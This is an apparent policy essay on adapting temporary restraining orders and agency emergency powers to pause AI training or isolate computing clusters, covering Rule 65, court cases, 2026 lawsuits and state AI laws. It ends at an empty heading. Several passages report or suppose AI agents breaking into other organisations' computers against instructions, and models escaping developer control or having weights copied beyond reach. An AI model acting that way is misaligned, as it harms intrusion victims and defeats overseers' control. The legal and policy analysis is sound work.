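# Temporary restraining orders as a model for emergency orders to pause AI training or isolate computing clusters

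## How a temporary restraining order works

A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short-term court order that prevents irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not adequately repair, until a judge can hold a hearing. A judge can issue a TRO within hours, sometimes ex parte, meaning after hearing only from the side requesting it. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) gives two examples: a former employee threatens to publish a company's trade secrets, and a neighbor plans to cut down a rare old tree on someone else's land. A court could award money afterwards in either case, but that would not make the information secret again or bring back the tree.

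American courts have used temporary restraining orders (TROs) against strikes, rallies and, in large numbers since 2025, the federal government. Some lawmakers now want a comparable power to issue AI emergency orders, which would be binding, time-limited orders to pause the training of an AI model, stop its use, or disconnect the computers that hold it from outside networks. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The TRO is a natural model to consider because Congress and the courts have spent more than a century working out how much a judge may do quickly, based on only one side's account.

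### From the sworn statement to the hearing

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the procedure in the federal courts. Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint it in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. An applicant (the person or public body asking for the order) who wants to proceed without notifying the other side must file a sworn statement or a sworn complaint. It must give specific facts that clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. A grave danger due next month would not qualify, because the court could hear both sides before then.

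The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing what efforts anyone made to notify the other side and why the court should not require notice. The committee that drafts the rules added this certificate in 1966. In its notes, printed in the United States Code's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (2010), the committee complained that judges had sometimes issued orders without notice when somebody could have telephoned the opposing lawyer. It considered a phone call better than no notice, but accepted that some situations call for giving none. A note from 2001 deals with one of them, the seizure of pirated copies, where a warning may allow the infringer to defeat the order before it arrives. The applicant must make a strong showing that notice would have that effect, and the judge should consider whether a milder order would be enough. The nearest AI parallel is a developer who,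 once warned, could copy a model to machines outside the court's reach.

If the judge agrees, the order must include the date and hour of issue, a description of the injury, and the reasons why the injury is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice. The order expires at a time the judge sets, no later than 14 days after its entry in the court record. (The limit was 10 days until December 2009.) The judge may extend it for a like period for good cause, and must put the reasons on the record. The ordinary maximum is therefore 28 days, unless the restrained party consents to a longer extension.

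Rule 65 also requires the judge to state the order's terms specifically and to describe the forbidden or required acts in the order itself, not by reference to another document. The order binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, but only once they have actual notice of it. A private applicant must provide security (money or a bond) to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt from this requirement.

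When a court issues an order without notice, it must schedule the follow-up hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of everything except older matters of the same kind. If the applicant does not press the case for a longer order at that hearing, the court must dissolve the existing one. The restrained party can also ask the judge to dissolve or change the order before the hearing, on two days' notice to the applicant or less if the court allows, and the judge must decide as promptly as justice requires.

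### The longer orders that follow

An injunction is a court order to do something or to refrain from doing it. The TRO is the shortest kind. The next kind, a preliminary injunction, can last until the court decides the case, but the court can issue it only after notice to the other side. The court issues a final or permanent injunction with its judgment, once the parties have had a full chance to prove their claims.

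A judge who grants a preliminary injunction has found that someone is likely to win, but has not decided the case. The findings at this stage do not bind the trial, because the judge made them in haste and on incomplete evidence. This applies even more strongly to a TRO. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a deaf graduate student had won a preliminary injunction that made his university pay for a sign-language interpreter. The university paid and the student graduated before the appeal was over, but the U.S. Supreme Court still sent the case back for a trial on who should bear the cost.

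The line between a TRO and a preliminary injunction is much less sharp. Samuel Bray (2026) points out in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that both have the same effect, since a court can punish disobedience of either as contempt, and that courts typically apply the same criteria to both. Those criteria are likely success in the case, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest (Executive Functions, *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0*, 2025). The two orders differ in speed, amount of evidence and duration, which are all matters of degree, and Bray finds nothing special about the fourteenth day. Thin evidence might justify a one-day order in one case and a hundred-day order in another.

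A dispute over teacher-training grants shows how the timing works and how hard it can be to distinguish a TRO from a preliminary injunction. Eight states sued the Department of Education on March 6, 2025, after it cancelled the grants. A federal judge in Massachusetts held a two-hour hearing and issued a 14-day TRO on March 10, later extending it to April 7. The judge heard argument on a preliminary injunction on March 28. Appeals courts generally cannot review a TRO, but in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court majority decided that this one had many hallmarks of a preliminary injunction, treated it as one, and suspended it on April 4. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that the order fell squarely within Rule 65's time limits and had three days left to run.

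An AI emergency order can therefore borrow the principle behind the 14-day limit, though the exact number of days is open to argument. A restraint based on weak evidence should be short, and a better hearing should follow quickly. The second hearing can change the outcome. In one of the 2025 cases Goldberg collects, a judge granted and then extended a TRO against recalling aid workers from abroad, but denied the preliminary injunction after full briefing and several hearings.

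### Why the order has to be short

The leading account of the purpose of an ex parte order comes from a case about a strike. In May 1970, food companies in California sued a local branch of the Teamsters union, alleging that its strike broke their collective agreements. A state judge issued a TRO the day the companies sued and modified it three days later. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to dissolve the order, but the judge refused on June 4. The strike stopped but resumed on November 30, and the federal judge then held the union in criminal contempt of the May order and fined it $200,000.

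In *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding because the order had expired on May 30, ten days after the case reached federal court, so the union could not have violated it in November. The companies argued that the union had already had its chance to oppose a longer order when it asked the judge to dissolve the TRO, but the Court held that the companies had the burden of proving they were entitled to a preliminary injunction. A judge who means to replace a TRO with a longer order must also issue a new order that clearly says so, because people who face punishment for disobedience should not have to guess how long an order lasts.

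These rulings rested on a view of the ex parte order as a tolerated exception. Congress first wrote the time limits into the Clayton Act of 1914, after complaints that judges had issued injunctions rashly and without notice. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an ex parte order may preserve the status quo and prevent irreparable harm "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer." (Which state of affairs counts as the status quo is often disputed.) The union's lawyer had received a phone call and argued in state court on the first day, but the Court still applied the time limit because same-day notice leaves no fair opportunity to prepare. The limit would presumably also apply after a hurried video call between officials and an AI company's lawyers.

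The strictness has a practical reason. In *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Flight Engineers' International Association*, a 1962 decision that *Granny Goose* cites, an appeals court observed that a union may have every right to strike and may have chosen a particularly good time to do so. A TRO prevents the union from striking at that time, before any judge has formed even a tentative view of whether it has the right to. The longer the order lasts, the more likely the right is to be worthless by the time the court recognizes it.

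### Why hearing one side is dangerous

The main problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968) was the lack of notice, not the order's duration. The National States Rights Party, a white supremacist group, held a rally near the courthouse in Princess Anne, Maryland, on August 6, 1966, and announced another for the following night. The first rally was tense enough that the authorities brought in about 60 state police. The next day, local officials obtained a 10-day order from a judge against rallies that would tend to disturb and endanger the county's citizens. They apparently made no effort to notify the organizers first, although their own petition said the organizers were in the area. Some of the organizers received the order at 6:10 that evening, and the second rally did not take place.

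The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the 10-day order because the judge had heard only from officials. It did not decide whether the danger could have justified stopping the rally. Facts about a volatile public event are hard to establish and harder to evaluate, and officials have a special interest in the outcome. An order issued this way is also likely to be too broad, because nobody at the hearing has a reason to propose a narrower one. Maryland allowed the organizers a hearing on two days' notice, but the Court gave this little weight. A later hearing might have shortened the ban, but it would have come too late for the August 7 rally.

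*Carroll* is a free-speech case and should be applied cautiously elsewhere. The Court also said that short ex parte orders have a legitimate place, and it left open cases where the applicant cannot reach the other side. But its account of how one-sided hearings go wrong applies well beyond speech, and with some force to AI. The company operating a model will usually know far more than any official about what the model is doing, which networks it can reach and which shutdown steps would destroy evidence. A judge who excludes the company loses the best-informed witness. The company also has the most to lose from an order, which is a reason to test its evidence against someone else's.

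### What an AI emergency order would command

An AI model consists of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A training run is a continuous computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights in small steps. It runs on a cluster, a group of AI computers linked so that they can share one job. Because hardware fails and lost work is expensive, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume.

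An order to pause training would require the developer to save a checkpoint, halt the computation, and keep it halted until a stated time. An order to stop a model's use would require shutting off the service through which staff or customers use the model, whether or not training was under way. Cluster isolation would disconnect the machines from outside networks but leave the hardware and data intact so investigators could examine them.

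An order to pause training and an order to isolate a cluster address different dangers, so the wrong one could leave the real danger in place. After a pause, the run's checkpoints remain on disk, and somebody could copy and run the weights they contain. An isolated cluster can keep training after its outside connections are cut.

The comparison with a TRO depends heavily on whether the developer saves a checkpoint before stopping. If it does, a pause delays the work but destroys almost none of it, and the developer can pick up where it left off if the order turns out to be a mistake. The delay may still matter a good deal, as it did to the striking union. Without a pause, the harm may be impossible to reverse. Bray argues that interim orders mainly protect the court's ability to give an effective remedy at the end, for example by stopping a party from selling a disputed pet, demolishing a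 disputed house or shipping a disputed Vermeer abroad. Copying a dangerous model's weights to an unknown machine is a similar case, because no later judgment could guarantee that every copy had been found.

### What might carry over

Five features of the TRO seem worth borrowing: its speed, its narrow purpose, its automatic expiry, the prompt hearing, and the burden on the applicant at that hearing. These features depend on one another. A judge can act within hours on thin evidence because the order only preserves the status quo and soon lapses. The expiry is an effective limit because the applicant must return with better proof to keep the restrictions in place. A statute that allowed equally fast orders with no expiry would grant the TRO's power without the conditions that made it acceptable.

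An AI emergency would strain all five of these features. A government applicant posts no security in federal court, and it would often ask a judge to trust its own account of the danger, which is what worried the Court in *Carroll*. The specific facts that Rule 65 requires might be server logs and test results that few judges can read unaided, and two weeks may be too little time for outside experts to check them. Automatic expiry is reassuring when lifting an order too soon would let a strike resume, but much less so when it could lead to mass casualties. Officials would then have an obvious argument for keeping the order in force until someone proved the system safe, which would reverse the burden that *Granny Goose* placed on the applicant. Which of the five features can survive under these conditions?

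## Finding a legal basis to halt AI development

A judge grants a TRO to protect the outcome of a lawsuit, and cannot issue one merely because he or she thinks an AI model is dangerous. The applicant needs a legal claim that the developer has broken or is about to break a law. The applicant also needs standing, which is a stake in the dispute that entitles them to sue, and a court with jurisdiction, or legal power, over the company.

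A small case from Virginia shows how a company opposes an application that is weak on these points. In 2025, Sumi Kim asked a federal court there for an emergency TRO against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and six other defendants, alleging intrusions into a software system of Kim's. OpenAI (2025) began its opposition by contesting jurisdiction, because it is a Delaware corporation with its main office in California and Kim had described nothing that it did in Virginia. It then argued that Kim could not sue for copyright infringement without first registering the copyright, and that the registration number in Kim's papers was only the case number of an application. Near the end, it argued in a single paragraph that Kim had shown no irreparable harm. Even if the facts were frightening, lawyers defending a training run would probably raise these points in the same order.

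### Who can sue over a danger to everyone

Standing is hard to establish for AI risk because the worst harms would fall on everybody. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury of its own, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. An advocacy group that fears humanity will lose control of AI faces the same injury as the rest of the population, and federal judges usually leave that kind of grievance to legislatures. Spending money on the problem does not help the group's case for standing much. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that medical associations could not gain standing by spending money to oppose federal rules on an abortion drug.

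Private plaintiffs can sue more easily in California, where the Unfair Competition Law lets them seek an injunction if they have lost money or property through an unlawful or unfair business practice. The state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, as long as it did not do so just to prepare a lawsuit. The state's attorney general can sue under the same law without having lost anything.

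### The suit to freeze development at five companies

These rules probably explain why the broadest case so far was filed in state court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms these models could cause. That argument would be hard to make successfully in federal court, but it closely follows the *Aetna* decision.

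The claim itself is a harder problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI
- the building of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board (artificial general intelligence or superintelligence)
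- the deployment of advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- the deployment of models that break into other people's computers
- the deployment of models that could slip out of the companies' control

A plaintiff who calls a practice unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law has to point to another law that it breaks. For hacking this is fairly easy, because breaking into computers is a crime under state and federal law, although those laws generally require that somebody intended the break-in. But no American statute forbids recursive self-improvement or building a superintelligence, so the plaintiffs turn to public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. They base this claim on both past incidents and the potential for future harm.

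Public nuisance law might provide a basis for halting AI development. It requires no statute about AI, and courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it causes damage. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for cleaning up old houses, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Both cases concerned products that had already been sold and had already harmed people. Halting the training of unreleased models because of what they might later do would extend nuisance law considerably further than the California court did.

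The nonprofits' suit is not yet an emergency case either. Early press reports describe a complaint that seeks an injunction but mention no motion for a TRO or a preliminary injunction. Bot Mutiny found that by November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

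The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." Such statements are good evidence that the companies know about the risk, but much weaker evidence for a TRO, because they give no reason to think the harm will arrive before a court can hear both sides.

### The suits brought by states

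State attorneys general do not have the nonprofits' standing problem, and one has already asked for an interim order. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, using the office's authority to enforce the state's consumer protection statute and common-law claims in the public interest. Jurisdiction became an issue almost immediately, when the case went to federal court. A judge there sent it back to the state courts, Dickerson (2026) reported in mid-September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

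On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a motion in the circuit court of Highlands County for a temporary injunction, the state's name for a preliminary injunction, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion also seeks to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

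The legal ground for stopping development is again public nuisance. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's lawyers calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man." Their evidence includes incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian government health site. They also argue that OpenAI's leaders, by calling for outside restraint, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

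The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it. An ordinary TRO would have expired by then, even with an extension. But the delay is weak evidence about how fast a court can act, because Florida did not ask for a TRO. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) first described the request as one for an emergency injunction and had to be corrected.

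An application can also lose its urgency if the company pauses voluntarily. OpenAI responded by saying that it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. A court order looks unnecessary during such a pause, but the company decides when the pause ends. In other fields, courts do not automatically drop a case because the defendant has stopped, but a judge deciding whether harm is imminent would surely take the pause into account.

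OpenAI also said that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. The argument is self-interested but has some merit, because a court order binds the parties, so an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue. The companies would also risk legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to stop. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

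Geography may also limit what a state court can order. In the June complaint, Florida asked the court to stop the alleged practices within the state and to abate the nuisance. A Florida judge can clearly restrict how a company sells ChatGPT to Floridians. It is much less clear that the judge can stop a computation on a cluster in another state because the resulting model may one day reach Florida. California is the safer forum for such an order because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there.

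On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. Most of their allegations concern children and misleading claims about safety, but some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states use the same lawyers and their complaints have much of their text in common, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out, but they filed separately. Eight judges could therefore rule differently on the same training run, and a single order would be enough to stop it.

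California's attorney general followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. The suit's legal theory is public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance keeps coming up even though California already has a statute written specifically for advanced AI.

### What the new AI statutes allow

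That statute is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

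California's SB 53 gives the attorney general a single remedy, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the law gives the attorney general no matching power to seek a pause in the training that the employee reported. New York's AI statute sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general also has a general power to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, so the state may still be able to seek a pause even if its AI statute doesn't provide for one.

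The duties these statutes impose matter more than who can enforce them. A judge could order a company to publish a required safety framework or report an incident, but neither order would stop a training run. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

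SB 53 is one partial exception because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised to stop training when a model showed some dangerous ability, and the company kept training anyway, it would be breaking the law. An attorney general could seek an injunction for that violation under the Unfair Competition Law, though the company would argue that the legislature had chosen penalties as the remedy. This seems to be the closest thing to an enforceable duty to pause in current American AI law. But the company writes the promise itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

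SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a report might give an applicant the specific facts a judge needs for a TRO, but the applicant would have to find the legal claim elsewhere.

### European orders over training data

The orders closest to a training pause come from Europe, where regulators and consumer groups have a legal claim that their American counterparts lack. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data, and training a model on people's posts counts as processing.

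The fastest court case was in Ireland. On May 7, 2024, the social network X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot. In early August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for X in the EU, went to the Irish High Court. For the first time, it used section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows it to seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting data processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. On August 8, about two days after the case first came to court, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1. X made the commitment permanent in September, and the case ended.

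This closely resembles a TRO, with an urgent application, a halt within days and no final decision on who was right. But the halt covered only one set of X's data, and the judge never had to decide whether the training was lawful. Grok's developer released the next version of the model on August 13, five days after the agreement.

Meta planned to start training its AI on May 27, 2025, using public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction, using a German statute that lets such associations sue over consumer and data protection. The court held a hearing on May 22 and refused the injunction the next day, less than two weeks after the application. On a preliminary view of the law, the judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, which is one of the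 legal grounds in the GDPR, and that it could not achieve its purpose as effectively by milder means. Meta had also removed some identifying details and given users a way to object. The association also argued that the training violated the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms that restricts combining personal data from different services. The judges rejected this argument because Meta was not linking data about the same individual across its services.

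Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection regulator ban data processing, temporarily or permanently, without applying to a court. Italy's regulator used this power against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, partly because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The regulator acted faster against the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, sending them questions on January 28, 2025, and ordering them to stop processing Italian users' data two days later. The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, an answer the regulator considered wholly inadequate.

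The authority could restrict DeepSeek's business with Italians, but it had no practical way to stop a training run in China. An American judge would face the same limit when issuing an order against a foreign developer.

European law also protects people whose data goes into a model, which is different from protecting people the model might harm. A data regulator might have no grounds to object to a very dangerous model trained on licensed or machine-generated text, yet it could stop the training of a harmless model that used posts it wasn't allowed to use. The Irish and Italian cases are therefore good evidence that a legal system can halt AI activity in about two days, but not that it can do so because the AI is dangerous.

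### Whether an order to stop would restrain speech

Even a sound claim would face a First Amendment objection. A prior restraint is an order that forbids expression in advance, and American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards. The government can get one for a short time. In June 1971 a federal judge issued a TRO that stopped *The New York Times* from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later.

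The First Amendment rule against prior restraints also applies to public nuisance claims. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that let a judge shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance. An AI company would argue that its models produce text, that people use them to write and learn, and that an order against a future model silences that speech before anyone has heard it. It could add that federal appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, and that the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information is speech.

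The government could reply to a First Amendment objection that training is a computation and that stopping a machine regulates conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that closing a New York adult bookstore because people used it for prostitution raised no First Amendment problem, although the owner could sell no books there during the closure. The closure was aimed at the prostitution, not the sale of books. By the same reasoning, an order to disconnect a cluster because agents running on it are breaking into hospitals is aimed at the break-ins, not what the agents write. The government could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an injunction against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when somebody ran it. Model weights have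 a weaker claim to protection than that program had, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them.

The argument that training is conduct rather than speech has limits, because a printing press is also a machine, and a government could censor publications by calling printing conduct and stopping the presses. The strength of an order's legal basis therefore depends largely on the judge's reason for it and on what it covers. Isolating a cluster after an intrusion is the easiest order to defend. A pause in training is harder to defend, especially if the stated fear is that the finished model will explain how to make a weapon, because the danger then lies in the information the model would convey. The government did, however, win a preliminary injunction in 1979 against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. A ban on publishing a model's weights comes closest to a classic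 prior restraint. Florida has made its own position harder to defend by asking in one motion for a stop to risky development and for limits on how ChatGPT talks.

Courts have not settled which side is right. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. In a damages suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A company that loses this argument in a damages case could still win it against an order to stop development, because the presumption against prior restraints would then favor the company.

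### Missing rules and missing procedures

The main obstacle in American law is identifying a law that a training run violates. Federal and state courts already have a procedure for fast orders that they could use against an AI company, but the judge would first have to find that the applicant is likely to win the case. For most of the dangers that worry the nonprofits and the states, the only possible grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, which no court is known to have applied to the development of an AI model. The consumer association in the Cologne case also had a fast procedure available, with standing, a court with jurisdiction and a hearing within days, but it lost because the judges thought the training was lawful.

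The gap is smaller for incidents already under way. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of a computer intrusion sue for an injunction if its losses are large enough. A company under attack from a developer's agents would have an injury of its own, and it could ask for a narrow, easily justified order requiring the developer to disconnect the machines responsible. The main uncertainty is intent, because the Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. A developer whose agent broke into a computer against instructions will say that nobody intended it. That defense becomes less convincing once the developer knows about the attack and leaves the agent running.

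A pause in training has no comparable legal basis. Before a faster procedure could help, a legislature would have to decide what developers may not do, such as continue a run after specified warning signs appear, and who may go to court over it. The legislature could also allow orders based on the danger alone, without a separate violation, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would. Applicants would then not have to fit a possible catastrophe into nuisance law, but whoever judges the danger would have far more discretion than a judge has under Rule 65, which requires an applicant to show both that harm is coming and that the law is probably on its side.

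## Choosing whether a judge or an agency acts first

If a legislature allows emergency orders based on danger alone, it has to decide who judges the danger. Under a court-first procedure, officials present their evidence to a judge, and the order takes effect only if the judge approves it. Under an agency-first procedure, an official's order takes effect immediately and a court reviews it afterwards. Congress has used both procedures for other hazards, and has also combined them by letting an agency act alone for a fixed period and requiring it to go to court to extend the restrictions.

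### Dangerous workplaces

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 sets out a court-first procedure for workplaces where a danger could cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An inspector who finds such a danger must warn the workers and the employer but cannot close the site. The Secretary of Labor must ask a federal district court for an order. The court follows Rule 65, except that a TRO issued without notice lasts at most five days instead of 14.

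Several details of section 13 would suit AI. The danger itself is the ground for the order. The order may remove people from a dangerous area, but it must exempt those who keep a continuous process ready to resume. A training run is a continuous process, so the equivalent exception would cover the engineers who save the checkpoint. If the Secretary arbitrarily declines to seek an order, a worker who might be injured can ask a court to compel the Secretary to seek one.

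Congress chose the court-first procedure deliberately. Earlier versions of the bill would have let Labor Department officials close a workplace themselves, but opponents thought this gave the officials too much power, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). For mines, Congress let the agency act first. Under the Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out, and the operator can contest the order later. Politics probably explains the difference between the two laws as much as the hazards do, since a trench can collapse as quickly as a mine tunnel.

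Courts can act quickly, although delay is the usual objection to requiring a court order first. California sued the federal government over withheld funding on January 8, 2026, and obtained a TRO the next day, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026). Disputes over federal funding depend mainly on statutes and documents, which judges are used to reading. Judges would need longer to interpret server logs. Even one day is a long time during a computer intrusion, which could spread to other networks before the government's lawyers had finished the sworn statements.

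Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would take the court-first route, with the Commerce Department asking a judge to block a model's release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

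Under the same draft, independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. A judge who ruled in a day would therefore be the fastest part of the process. AI safety advocates have strongly opposed the draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill. Neely thinks the outcome depends on less conspicuous clauses, such as the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply.

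### Grounded aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot or airline needs to fly. Normally an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, puts the FAA's order on hold. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect despite the appeal. The pilot or airline then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while it considers the appeal. Otherwise the order stays in force, and the Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after pilots complained that the FAA declared emergencies too readily.

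The FAA's emergency order process is a good design because it splits the decision. The FAA has the engineers and inspectors and can act in an hour, but reviewers outside the agency rule within about a week on whether the urgency was justified. The reviewers also know aviation, so they need less explanation than a district judge would.

The fast review covers only orders against certificates, so operators get much less protection when the FAA grounds a type of aircraft. On March 13, 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the FAA issued an emergency order that stopped American operators from flying the Boeing 737 MAX. An operator who disagreed had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The order had no expiry date, and the FAA lifted it 20 months later. Few people now think the grounding was a mistake, but a mistaken one could have lasted just as long under the same procedure.

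The 737 MAX case also shows an advantage agencies have over courts. A single order reached every airline that flew the plane, whereas Florida's proposed injunction would restrain only OpenAI. An agency that found the same flaw in several companies' models could pause all of them at once.

### Agency orders that lapse

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act is meant to let an agency act quickly while keeping a judge involved. When pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger to public health, welfare or the environment, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask a district court to stop it. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect the public, the EPA can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately. The order lapses after 60 days unless the EPA sues within that time. If it sues, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

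The EPA used this power against the Limetree Bay oil refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands. The refinery had showered nearby homes with oil droplets, and on May 14, 2021, the EPA ordered it to pause operations for up to 60 days. On July 12, with the order about to lapse, the government sued. The deadline brought the case before a judge, but the case also shows that an agency can use nearly all the time it is given before going to court.

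The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also lets an official act before a judge does, but for a shorter time. The government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap first, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally cannot use what it learned. An official who acts too hastily therefore risks losing the use of that information, while the EPA faces no comparable penalty.

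FISA is a less reassuring model in another respect, because the judge hears only the government. The target of a wiretap isn't told about it and so can't contest the application, and the court has approved the great majority of applications. An AI company would know about an order to pause its training run and could appear at the hearing, so the court should be able to test the evidence better.

Congress has lengthened both time limits. It originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours under FISA, then raised this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA at first had to sue to get any order. In 1977 Congress let the agency issue its own orders for up to 24 hours, and in 1990 it raised that limit to 60 days. Officials presumably found the shorter limits hard to meet, perhaps with good reason. A legislature that picks a short limit for AI emergency orders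 should expect requests to lengthen it.

### When officials may act before a hearing

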